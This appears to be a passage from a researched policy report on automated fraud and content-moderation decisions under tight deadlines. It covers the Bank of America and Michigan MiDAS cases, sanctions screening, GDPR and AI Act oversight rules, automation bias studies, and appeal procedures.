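On 14 July 2022, the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million, according to the OCC (2022). The bank consented to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings.

The CFPB ordered the bank to repay the transfers it had wrongly refused to refund and to pay a lump sum for the harm caused by the loss of access. Customers with larger losses could submit evidence to an independent administrator. According to the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* case page, the direct and consequential harm came to hundreds of millions of dollars.

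The order also bars the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing an account on unemployment benefit cards based solely on an automated fraud filter. The bank must consider all relevant information, including its own records, and let Californian customers try to verify their identity at a branch. It also had to assess the risk of another surge.

The OCC has since ended its 2022 order, according to Reg Report's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026), which covered the regulator's June announcements. In late June, the CFPB's case page did not show that the CFPB had ended its own order. In a similar case, the CFPB (2025) ended an order against U.S. Bank over unemployment benefit cards after the bank paid a $15 million penalty and compensated customers.

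The Californian customers are still suing Bank of America. The court certified five classes in June 2025, and on 18 August 2026 the judge refused to dismiss most of the claims, according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). More than 100,000 people can now seek triple damages under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, as well as punitive damages. A trial has to resolve whether the bank acted with malice or oppression, which the judge found to be in genuine dispute, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion*, a statement by Altshuler Berzon, one of the customers' law firms.

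The bank argues that it has already repaid everyone in full and that the classes include criminals. *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (Perera, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the bank asked the court to break up the classes because of new evidence of benefits fraud. The fraud argument has some force because nobody knows exactly which claims were honest, but the bank would know more if it had investigated the claims when they arrived.

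Penalties for letting criminals through can be much larger. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against the same bank, over five times the $225 million from 2022. The *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, concerns violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires controls against money laundering. The two cases involve different conduct and the 2022 figure excludes redress, so they don't show exactly how much each type of error costs. A compliance officer comparing the headlines would still conclude that missing a criminal costs more.

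### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake even though it could have taken as long as it needed to decide whether people had defrauded it. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, often over benefits they had received years earlier.

MiDAS looked for discrepancies in claimants' records, such as differences between the income a claimant and an employer had reported. According to the allegations in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the system sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden income. The system sent people it flagged a multiple-choice questionnaire. If they didn't answer within ten days, or gave an answer the program treated as unsatisfactory,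 it found them guilty of fraud.

Many people never saw the accusation. Kohl explains in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency searched records going back to 2007 and sent decisions to outdated addresses. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency treated the decision as final. It demanded the benefits back, plus a 400% penalty and interest. One of Kohl's clients, a disabled veteran who had received $8,946, got a bill for more than $50,000.

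The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. Kohl, who represented many of the accused, treats this as evidence that the state profited from the errors. The state also had reasons to look for fraud. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and that the state auditor found it might have missed millions in overpayments. A spokeswoman told Northern Express that MiDAS was meant to free up resources for people who qualified for benefits. The agency also laid off many of its staff, so cost explains much of its choice to automate.

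Published error rates for MiDAS range from 44% to 93%, depending on which cases they cover.

| Figure | Cases covered |
|---|---|
| 93% wrong | An early review of findings that no person had checked |
| 85% wrong | All 40,195 cases the computer decided alone |
| 44% wrong | The 22,589 cases in which staff had some involvement |

The first figure comes from InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, published while the state was still reviewing cases. Kohl applies it to all roughly 60,000 fraud findings, which overstates the number of wrong findings. The agency finished its review in 2017. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85% of the accusations. The table uses the breakdown from Robert Charette's 2018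 *IEEE Spectrum* article on MiDAS, which applies the 85% only to the fully automated cases. Across both groups, about 70% of the findings were wrong.

Staff involvement seems to have helped, but the agency still got nearly half of those cases wrong. One group of cases may have been harder than the other, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure the value of human review.

The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015 and announced $20.8 million in refunds two years later. The refunds didn't compensate people who had gone bankrupt or lost their homes. Some of them brought a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The attorney general announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge approved it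 in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Carr estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

In Michigan, the short time limits applied to the claimants. The agency could look back six years for evidence of fraud, but claimants had 30 days to answer a letter, even if they had moved and it was sent to their old address.

### Checking customers instead of transfers

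European lawmakers kept the ten-second deadline for instant transfers but removed one of the checks that banks had been trying to complete in that time. Banks must not move money for people whose assets the European Union has frozen, so many banks used to compare the names on every transfer with the sanctions lists. Names are a poor way to identify people, and this produced many false matches. An employee could clear a false match on an ordinary transfer later that day, but the bank had no time to check a match on an instant transfer and refused the payment.

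Since 9 January 2025, the Instant Payments Regulation has required banks that offer instant euro transfers to check their own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once every calendar day. They must also check immediately after a new listing or an amendment takes effect. Neither bank may repeat this check on the payer or the recipient during a transfer.

This works because being on a sanctions list is a fact about a person, which the bank can check before any payment begins. A customer who shares a name with a sanctioned general might previously have had transfers refused repeatedly. Now the bank can compare dates of birth once, record that the two are different people, and rely on that record until the list or the customer's details change.

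The new system depends on the other bank having checked its own customers properly. Banks must still check for fraud within the ten seconds, because fraud usually involves a particular payment and a bank can't know the day before that a customer will be tricked.

Banks have to report what share of instant transfers they reject because of sanctions measures. Those reports should eventually show whether that share has fallen. A fall wouldn't show whether more sanctioned money is getting through, since banks can't report sanctioned people they failed to identify.

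### Giving British banks more time

Britain extended the deadline instead. Banks there must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day, although most electronic payments arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed them to delay a suspicious outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. A bank that receives such an order on a Monday can therefore hold it until Friday.

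The bank may delay a payment only if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has used fraud or dishonesty to bring about the payment. It may use the extra time only to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police, and decide whether to pay. It must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them. It must cover any interest or charges the delay causes.

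A high fraud score alone may not justify delaying a payment. At the lower threshold in the example above, only one alert in 37 was correct, which would be weak grounds for suspecting any particular payment. An analyst would need more specific evidence first, such as a new recipient and a customer who is on the phone to a supposed police officer. The delay is most useful then, because victims of such scams often insist that the payment is genuine, and several days give the bank time to persuade them otherwise.

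The 5,139 alerts in the example take 857 hours to review whether the bank has one day or four, and more alerts arrive the next morning. A longer deadline helps the bank handle surges and slow replies, as it did in the staffing calculations for removal orders, but it doesn't make up for permanent understaffing.

The effects of the British rule are hard to isolate because another rule took effect three weeks before it, on 7 October 2024. The earlier rule requires banks to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. This gave both firms a strong new reason to stop scams, so a fall in losses after October 2024 could come from either rule. The refund rule also makes a missed scam much more expensive for banks than an unnecessary delay, which will encourage them to hold more genuine payments.

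### Language models in sanctions screening

Better software could also reduce false matches. Banks usually compare names by fuzzy matching, which measures how many letters two names have in common or how many edits would turn one into the other. It can match "Mohammed" with "Muhammad", but it may also match two unrelated companies because both names end in "Trading International".

Jeffrey Allen and Max Hatfield of the US Federal Reserve Board compared fuzzy matching with four families of language models in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025). The programs had to judge whether names and addresses referred to the same person or organisation. On average, across a range of realistic thresholds, the language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more true matches.

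The language models were, on average, more than 10,000 times slower than fuzzy matching. If a fuzzy comparison takes a tenth of a millisecond, a language model that much slower takes a second. It could make only about ten comparisons in sequence before an instant transfer was due, and a sanctions list may contain thousands of names. Allen and Hatfield therefore tested a cascade, which uses exact and fuzzy matching for the easy cases and a language model for the uncertain ones. The cascade was as accurate as using the language model for everything and nearly twice as fast. Smaller language models also performed about as well as larger ones, so using them would save more time.

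GPT-6 Sol could make one or two such judgments during a ten-second payment if it ran as fast as it did in the hate speech tests by Paschalides and colleagues. Banks have hours instead of seconds for the EU's daily customer check, which suits a slow, accurate model even better.

The case for using a language model in fraud disputes is more speculative. Reading 188,000 short claims would cost about $220 at GPT-6 Sol's price in the same tests, and even a thousand times that would be far less than the penalties Bank of America paid. A model with access to the bank's records could have detected that McClure lived 127 miles from the cash machine. But deciding whether a claimant is lying is a much broader task than comparing names, and thieves would soon learn what a convincing claim looks like. A bank could reasonably start by letting the model approve claims that the bank's own records support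 and leaving every denial to an investigator.

### From payments to posts

Provisional credit is the most useful idea that platforms could borrow from banking. The bank credits the customer's account by the deadline and makes its final decision later. A platform does something similar when it hides an intimate image while it examines a removal request. The comparison fails for news and political speech, where hiding a post for 45 days may do as much damage as deleting it. Money is easier to give back, but a customer who couldn't buy food in January got little help from a refund in April.

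Platforms could also do more work before the deadline starts, as European banks now do with sanctions. A platform can verify the authorities entitled to send it orders, and an internet regulator can list the shared addresses that nobody should block. Neither can decide in advance whether a new post is illegal, just as a bank can't check a payment for fraud before the customer orders it.

Banks can find out the truth more easily than platforms can. An analyst can settle many alerts by calling the customer and asking whether they sent the money. A platform that asks someone whether their post is defamatory will learn only what that person thinks. Banks also know how much money is at risk in each payment, while a platform has to guess how much harm a post may do, perhaps from how many people have seen it.

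The largest difference is legal. Regulation E requires a bank to investigate reasonably before rejecting a claim and to prove that the customer authorised the transfer. Regulators could therefore punish Bank of America for wrongful automated denials, and its customers could sue for triple damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't require a platform to investigate before removing a post, so someone whose lawful post is removed has no comparable claim under it.

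## Keeping a person in the decision when time is short

Bank of America's filter rejected claims without anyone looking at them. Other firms have an employee confirm each decision the software proposes, which lets them truthfully say that people decide. Whether those employees prevent mistakes depends on their working conditions, most of which are harder to provide under a short deadline.

### What a reviewer needs

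Human review means that a person who can change the outcome examines the case. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that this person needs enough control over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions.

Reviewers need enough time to judge each case. The frontline moderators described to FRA had 10 to 20 seconds for each post, which is long enough to recognise an execution video but not to read the thread around a sarcastic reply. Reviewers also need the information that could prove the software wrong. For example, an employee who saw only that the filter had flagged Lindsay McClure's claim would have had no reason to doubt the flag, but one who also saw her address would have noticed how far from home the withdrawal was.

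Reviewers must know the language of the post and the legal test, and they must be able to reject the software's proposal without asking permission. FRA's interviewees also described quotas on how many posts a moderator may pass to a specialist. Such quotas limit reviewers' freedom to reject a proposal, even if the rules grant it.

Reviewers should also be able to disagree with the software without penalty. A reviewer who approves a wrongful removal rarely hears about it, because few users appeal, but one who rejects a justified removal may expose the firm to a fine. If managers also rate reviewers on speed, or on how often they agree with the software, approving is the safest choice for the reviewer.

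### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article applies to both fixed rules and machine learning, so it would cover a filter like Bank of America's.

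A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. The preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law might authorise. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore often allows software to decide first, as long as a person is available afterwards.

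An organization can't avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves everything. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

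In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule on automated decisions to firms that only supply a score. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor rating. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could have been left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to.

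The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks. If a bank freezes nearly every account that scores above a threshold, the company may be making the decisions, even though a bank employee signs each one. The ruling concerned credit, however, and the court did not specify how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Freezing an account that receives someone's salary clearly affects that person significantly, while deleting one holiday photo doesn't, and many removals fall somewhere in between. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to X, which had automatically made it harder to find an account that a Dutch user relied on for work. Moderation can therefore come under Article 22, but one ruling by a lower court doesn't establish that most removals do.

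### Article 14 of the AI Act and the digital omnibus

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case.

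Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and most moderation and payment screening is not classed as high-risk. Annex III of the act lists the main high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and credit scoring. Content moderation is not on the list, and the entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The annex includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits, so a European agency that used AI to do what Michigan's MiDAS did would probably have to comply. MiDAS might not have counted as AI, because the act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

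The EU has since amended the act through a package called the digital omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, it took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030. None of the changes Cooley lists brings moderation or fraud detection into the high-risk category. One change may make competent review less likely, because firms no longer have to "ensure" that their staff understand AI. Instead, the European Commission and member states must help firms develop that understanding.

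A second omnibus would amend the GDPR, but it isn't law yet, so the existing Article 22 still applies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also have let firms use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision instead. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop these changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had settled their position on 21 October. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February and that negotiations will follow.

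| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 for most Annex III systems |
| Removing a post | Only if the effect on the person is significant | No |
| Freezing a bank account for suspected fraud | Usually, unless a person is meaningfully involved | Generally no |
| Accusing someone of benefit fraud | Usually, unless a person is meaningfully involved | Probably, if a public authority uses AI |
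| Simple rules written by people | Yes | Probably not |

Where neither article applies, a platform may still have duties under narrower laws. For example, the EU's terrorist content regulation requires human oversight of a platform's own technical measures.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when checking it oneself would have shown it to be wrong. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues on classifying illegal posts, wrong assistance misled people less often when it gave arguments for and against several provisions instead of suggesting one.

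Participants were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it was plausible. For a post that was incitement to hatred, they were more likely to accept "incitement to crime" than a suggestion from an unrelated area, such as data forgery. Participants also had to explain their choices, and two trained raters scored the explanations. The scores were not reliably lower when the assistance was wrong. A manager who reads only the reasons in a case file may therefore be unable to tell which reviewers followed a bad suggestion.

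Ordinary internet users may be more prone to automation bias than professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, or experts working outside their normal role. The evidence was much weaker where experts did their usual work. This gives some reason to expect less bias from an experienced fraud analyst, but a contractor with 15 seconds per post and a daily target has much in common with the paid online workers.

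In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. In both rounds, half the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall but led some of them to abandon correct answers. The rate of these reversals was about 7%, within the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

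The time limit did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts moved their estimates further towards the AI's. That distinction is hard to apply to a decision about whether to remove a post, which has only two outcomes. A stronger pull towards the software's answer might change the decision of a reviewer who is nearly undecided and make no difference to one who is sure that the post is lawful. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less, so time pressure doesn't seem to have the same effect on every task.

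Training may make people less prone to automation bias when they have to decide quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a military target. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias. They had received instruction in using AI, but they had also chosen a military career and volunteered for the study, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training. The study also doesn't show what either group would have done with more time.

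People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after their combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. A compliance reviewer who distrusts the software too much will leave unlawful posts online.

The design of the reviewer's screen also affects the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A tool that lets reviewers approve a removal with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it will therefore produce more approvals.

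People can become worse at reviewing software's decisions as the software becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People can also miss more targets simply because the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

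A firm can still be better off with more accurate software, even if its reviewers become complacent. If the software makes 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 60% of them, 40 remain. If better software makes 30 mistakes and complacent reviewers catch only 10%, 27 remain. But in the second case the reviewers catch only three mistakes, so the firm shouldn't describe them as a strong safeguard.

### YouTube without reviewers, and Cigna with them

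YouTube's experience in 2020 shows what can happen when software replaces human reviewers. When the pandemic emptied its review offices in March, the company let software remove many videos that a person would normally have checked first. It removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from about 6.1 million in the previous quarter. Uploaders appealed against roughly 320,000 of the removals, the *Financial Times* reported that September, and YouTube restored about half of those videos, compared with about 25% of appealed videos in the previous quarter. YouTube then brought back more human review.

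The restored videos were only about 1.4% of all removals, but most uploaders never appeal, so neither 1.4% nor 50% is the software's error rate. YouTube had also accepted lower accuracy in areas such as child safety and violent extremism because it preferred removing too much to removing too little. Some of the additional mistakes came from that choice rather than from the reviewers' absence. YouTube was enforcing its own rules and faced no statutory deadline for these decisions.

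Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna remained formally in charge of denying claims that software had flagged. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes the system, called PxDx, which compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, often as part of a batch. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each claim.

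Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, that the system was simple sorting software and not AI, and that the review happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care. The last point fairly answers the charge that the system stopped patients from being treated, but not the complaint that they received bills. It also doesn't explain what a doctor could have contributed in 1.2 seconds. A doctor's signature suggests that someone exercised medical judgment. If the check is as simple as Cigna says, the company could instead have described these as automated denials and offered patients an easy way to reach a doctor.

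### What Bluesky's delays suggest about who decides

Outsiders can rarely measure how long a platform's reviewers spend on a case. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, is a partial exception because it publishes a log of its moderation labels. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) analysed labels on about 10.7 million posts from 2025. They measured the time between a post's publication and its label, assuming that software applies labels within seconds while people take hours or days. They also judged 1,000 of the labelled posts themselves.

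| Label | Median delay | Middle half of delays | Posts the researchers also judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 2.8 to 9.8 seconds | 100% |
| Nudity | 8.1 seconds | 4.6 to 33.9 seconds | 94% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 5.7 to 19 seconds | 92% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 1.4 to 15.7 days | 51% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 3.6 to 20.5 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 13 days | 4 to 47 days | 67% |

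Bluesky's own transparency report supports the assumption. It states that people apply the "rude", "threat" and "intolerant" labels, and applied 18% of the "nudity" labels and 8% of the "self-harm" ones. The platform therefore seems to divide the work sensibly, with software handling explicit images and people handling insults and threats.

The lower agreement on the human labels doesn't show that people are worse moderators than software, because people had the harder cases and the researchers judged each post without the conversation around it. The researchers agreed with Bluesky on 91% of posts that started a thread but only 72% of replies, and almost all the "rude" posts were replies. Bluesky's moderators may have been right about many of the "rude" posts because they could read the thread.

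A long delay is weak evidence of careful thought, because a post may wait eight days in a queue and then get ten seconds of attention. Some slow labels may not involve individual review. Half of the roughly 214,000 takedown labels arrived between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after publication, and the removed posts included a very large number of duplicates. Singh and colleagues class these labels as having more human oversight, but such regular timing could equally come from a bulk removal that runs a few times a day.

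Human moderators also miss many harmful posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 27 harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of those, all in categories that software handles, and none of the 17 that called for a human decision. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because moderators mostly see posts that somebody has reported.

Most of these labels enforce Bluesky's own rules. The platform handles national legal demands through separate country services, which had issued only 68 labels for Germany, 31 for Turkey and 16 for Brazil. These labels came between days and nearly a year after the content was published. Because the delays weren't measured from the arrival of an order, they don't show whether Bluesky met any deadline. With so few cases, Bluesky could easily have had a person read each one.

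### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 policies and argues that requiring a human in the loop can do harm. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, because they can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green also concludes that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a questionable algorithm on the grounds that an official will check its output, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

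Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Green's argument about governments applies easily to firms. India's requirement of "appropriate human oversight" lets a platform point to its reviewers without showing that they catch errors. At Cigna, the doctors' signatures made the denials look like medical decisions.

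One reply is that reviewers serve purposes besides catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a person in an automated system may have, including giving reasons, slowing the process down and treating the people affected with dignity. They want lawmakers to specify which role they intend. A person whose account is frozen may value being able to explain the situation to an employee, even one who rarely changes the result. This reply works better for appeals than for moderation by someone the user never meets.

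Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that individual overseers are unreliable and looks for ways to compensate, such as having several people decide together, limiting their terms and making them justify their decisions. Courts and parliaments use similar methods because they don't trust individual officials either. These methods take time, so a platform could hardly convene a panel for each post under a three-hour limit, but it could have a panel approve the software's rules and thresholds in advance.

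The evidence only partly supports Green's first conclusion, because people do catch some errors. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when staff were involved, although the cases may have differed. The second conclusion is harder to test because it depends on whether an institution would have rejected the system if nobody had promised to oversee it. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable either way, and a firm can meet it by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

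### What happens to 1,000 proposed removals

Suppose software proposes removing 1,000 posts, 100 of which are lawful. Reviewers who catch 60% of these mistakes let 40 lawful posts be removed, while rushed reviewers who catch 10% let 90 be removed. In both cases, the firm can say that a person approved every removal.

The difference may be hard to see in the firm's own statistics. The careful reviewers overturn 6% of the proposals and the rushed ones only 1%. A manager who assumed that reviewers catch every error would conclude from the 1% rate that the software is 99% accurate, when it is 90% accurate, and might decide that it needs less review.

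Careful reviewers also reject some correct proposals. If they reject 2% of the 900 correct ones, 18 unlawful posts stay up. A firm that fears a penalty for each such post may therefore prefer rushed reviewers, even apart from the wages it saves.

The firm can also choose when people review and which cases they see. The table assumes a careful review takes ten minutes and catches 60% of mistakes, while a rushed one takes 36 seconds and catches 10%. It also assumes 70 of the 100 mistakes are among the 200 proposals the software is least certain about. It leaves out correct removals that reviewers reject, to keep the comparison simple.

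| Design | Reviewing time | Lawful posts removed, at least briefly | Lawful posts still down after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of everything before removal | 167 hours | 40 | 40 |
| Rushed review of everything before removal | 10 hours | 90 | 90 |
| Immediate removal, then careful review of everything | 167 hours | 100 | 40 |
| Careful review of the 200 least certain before removal | 33 hours | 58 | 58 |
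| Immediate removal, then careful review of 50 at random | 8 hours | 100 | 97 |

Careful review before removal protects lawful posts best, but the deadline determines whether a firm has enough staff to do it. If all 1,000 proposals arrive together, the firm needs about 56 people working without a break to finish in three hours, but only four to finish in 48. The method suits long deadlines, low volumes such as those of EU terrorist content orders, and posts whose removal would do serious harm even if brief, such as news reports just before an election.

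Removing the posts immediately and reviewing them afterwards meets any deadline. Seven people could then complete the same careful review within 24 hours, but all 100 lawful posts would go offline for a while. The firm also has no legal deadline for finishing the review, so it may postpone it when new orders arrive. Where no official order requires the removal, a firm could set its system to restore each post after 24 hours unless a reviewer has confirmed the decision, so that delay no longer favours removal. The firm also has to be willing to correct its mistakes. In India, Meta reportedly waits for a government order before restoring a post it knows it removed wrongly.

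Reviewing only the uncertain cases prevents 42 mistakes in 33 hours, compared with 60 in 167 hours for reviewing everything. This works only if the software's mistakes tend to be among its uncertain cases. Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence for this in 36 harmful posts that Bluesky's image filter had missed. The classifier scored 22 of them fairly high for harmful content but below the fixed threshold, so a rule that sent such posts to a person could have caught them. In the other 14, none of the scores the filter used came near its threshold, so nobody would have reviewed them. The software also makes some mistaken removals with very high confidence, such as when an image perfectly matches one that an official should never have ordered removed.

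Showing reviewers the software's answer only after they have recorded their own may also help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar methods on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance on AI compared with just explaining its suggestions. Participants least liked the methods that helped most. Recording an answer first also takes more of the reviewer's time, so it is more practical for 200 uncertain cases than for 1,000 routine ones.

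Random checks prevent few mistakes directly, but they include cases about which the software was confident, which reviewers could not otherwise find without much more work. The checks can count only the errors that reviewers recognise. In the example, a check of 50 removals would contain about five mistakes, of which the reviewers would find three.

To measure how well reviewers catch errors, the firm takes posts that lawyers have already judged lawful, puts them in the normal queue as proposed removals, and counts how many of those removals the reviewers reject. The system must recognise the planted cases so that it doesn't take down a real post when a reviewer approves the removal. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Fifty planted cases are enough to distinguish the careful team from the rushed one. If a team rejects 30 of them,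 its true catch rate is probably between about 46% and 72%. If it rejects five, the rate is probably between 4% and 21%.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. But if managers punish people for missing them, reviewers may start rejecting correct proposals to be safe, so the queue should also include planted posts that lawyers have judged unlawful. The firm also has to run the test at the speed of a normal shift, because a team that catches 60% of planted errors on a quiet afternoon may catch far fewer during a surge at three in the morning.

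## Telling the affected person and hearing the appeal

Even careful reviewers miss some wrongful removals, and a firm usually finds out about them only if the person affected learns of the decision and objects. Most laws give the firm far more time to answer an objection than to remove a post.

| Law | Time to remove or block | Time to answer an objection |
|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation, order from another member state | One hour | 72 hours for the authority in the platform's home country |
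| EU terrorist content regulation, platform's own measures | No fixed limit | Two weeks |
| India, IT Rules | Three hours | Generally seven days |
| Italy, Piracy Shield | 30 minutes | Up to five days |
| United States, copyright | "Expeditiously" | 10 to 14 business days after a counter-notice |
| United States, TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours | No procedure |
| EU, Digital Services Act | No fixed hours | No fixed hours for the platform, normally 90 days for an out-of-court body |

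India's seven days are 56 times as long as its three hours, and Italy's five days are 240 times as long as its 30 minutes. Some difference makes sense, because a harmful post can spread within hours and an objection often raises facts that the platform has to check. But that doesn't justify having no limit for complaints, because a platform could then always handle new orders before old complaints.

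### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user can get reasons from the platform, complain to it, take the dispute to an out-of-court body, and sue.

The platform must send its reasons no later than the day it restricts a post, suspends an account or stops a user from earning money on the service. It must give the facts, say whether it used software to find the post or decide the case, name the law or platform rule that the user allegedly broke, and explain how to challenge the decision. The text published by the Council of the EU requires the reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". These requirements don't apply when the platform acts on an official order, but a separate article requires it to tell the user about the order and the reasons for it.

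The stated ground also determines where the user can appeal. Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court body in Dublin, checks decisions only against a platform's own rules. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened on 8 September, decides whether content is illegal. A user who doesn't know whether the platform applied its own rules or the law can't tell which body to appeal to.

Users often complain that the reasons they are given are too vague to answer. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost his Facebook account and two linked Instagram accounts this spring. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Meta's email gave him no specific reason. When he followed the link to appeal, he saw a notice that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't sent any. Meta told the site that its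 explanations comply with the act.

A user has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge, and so does someone who reported a post that the platform left up. The platform must handle complaints in a timely and diligent way, and reverse a wrong decision "without undue delay". It may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Platforms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover are generally exempt from the complaint rules.

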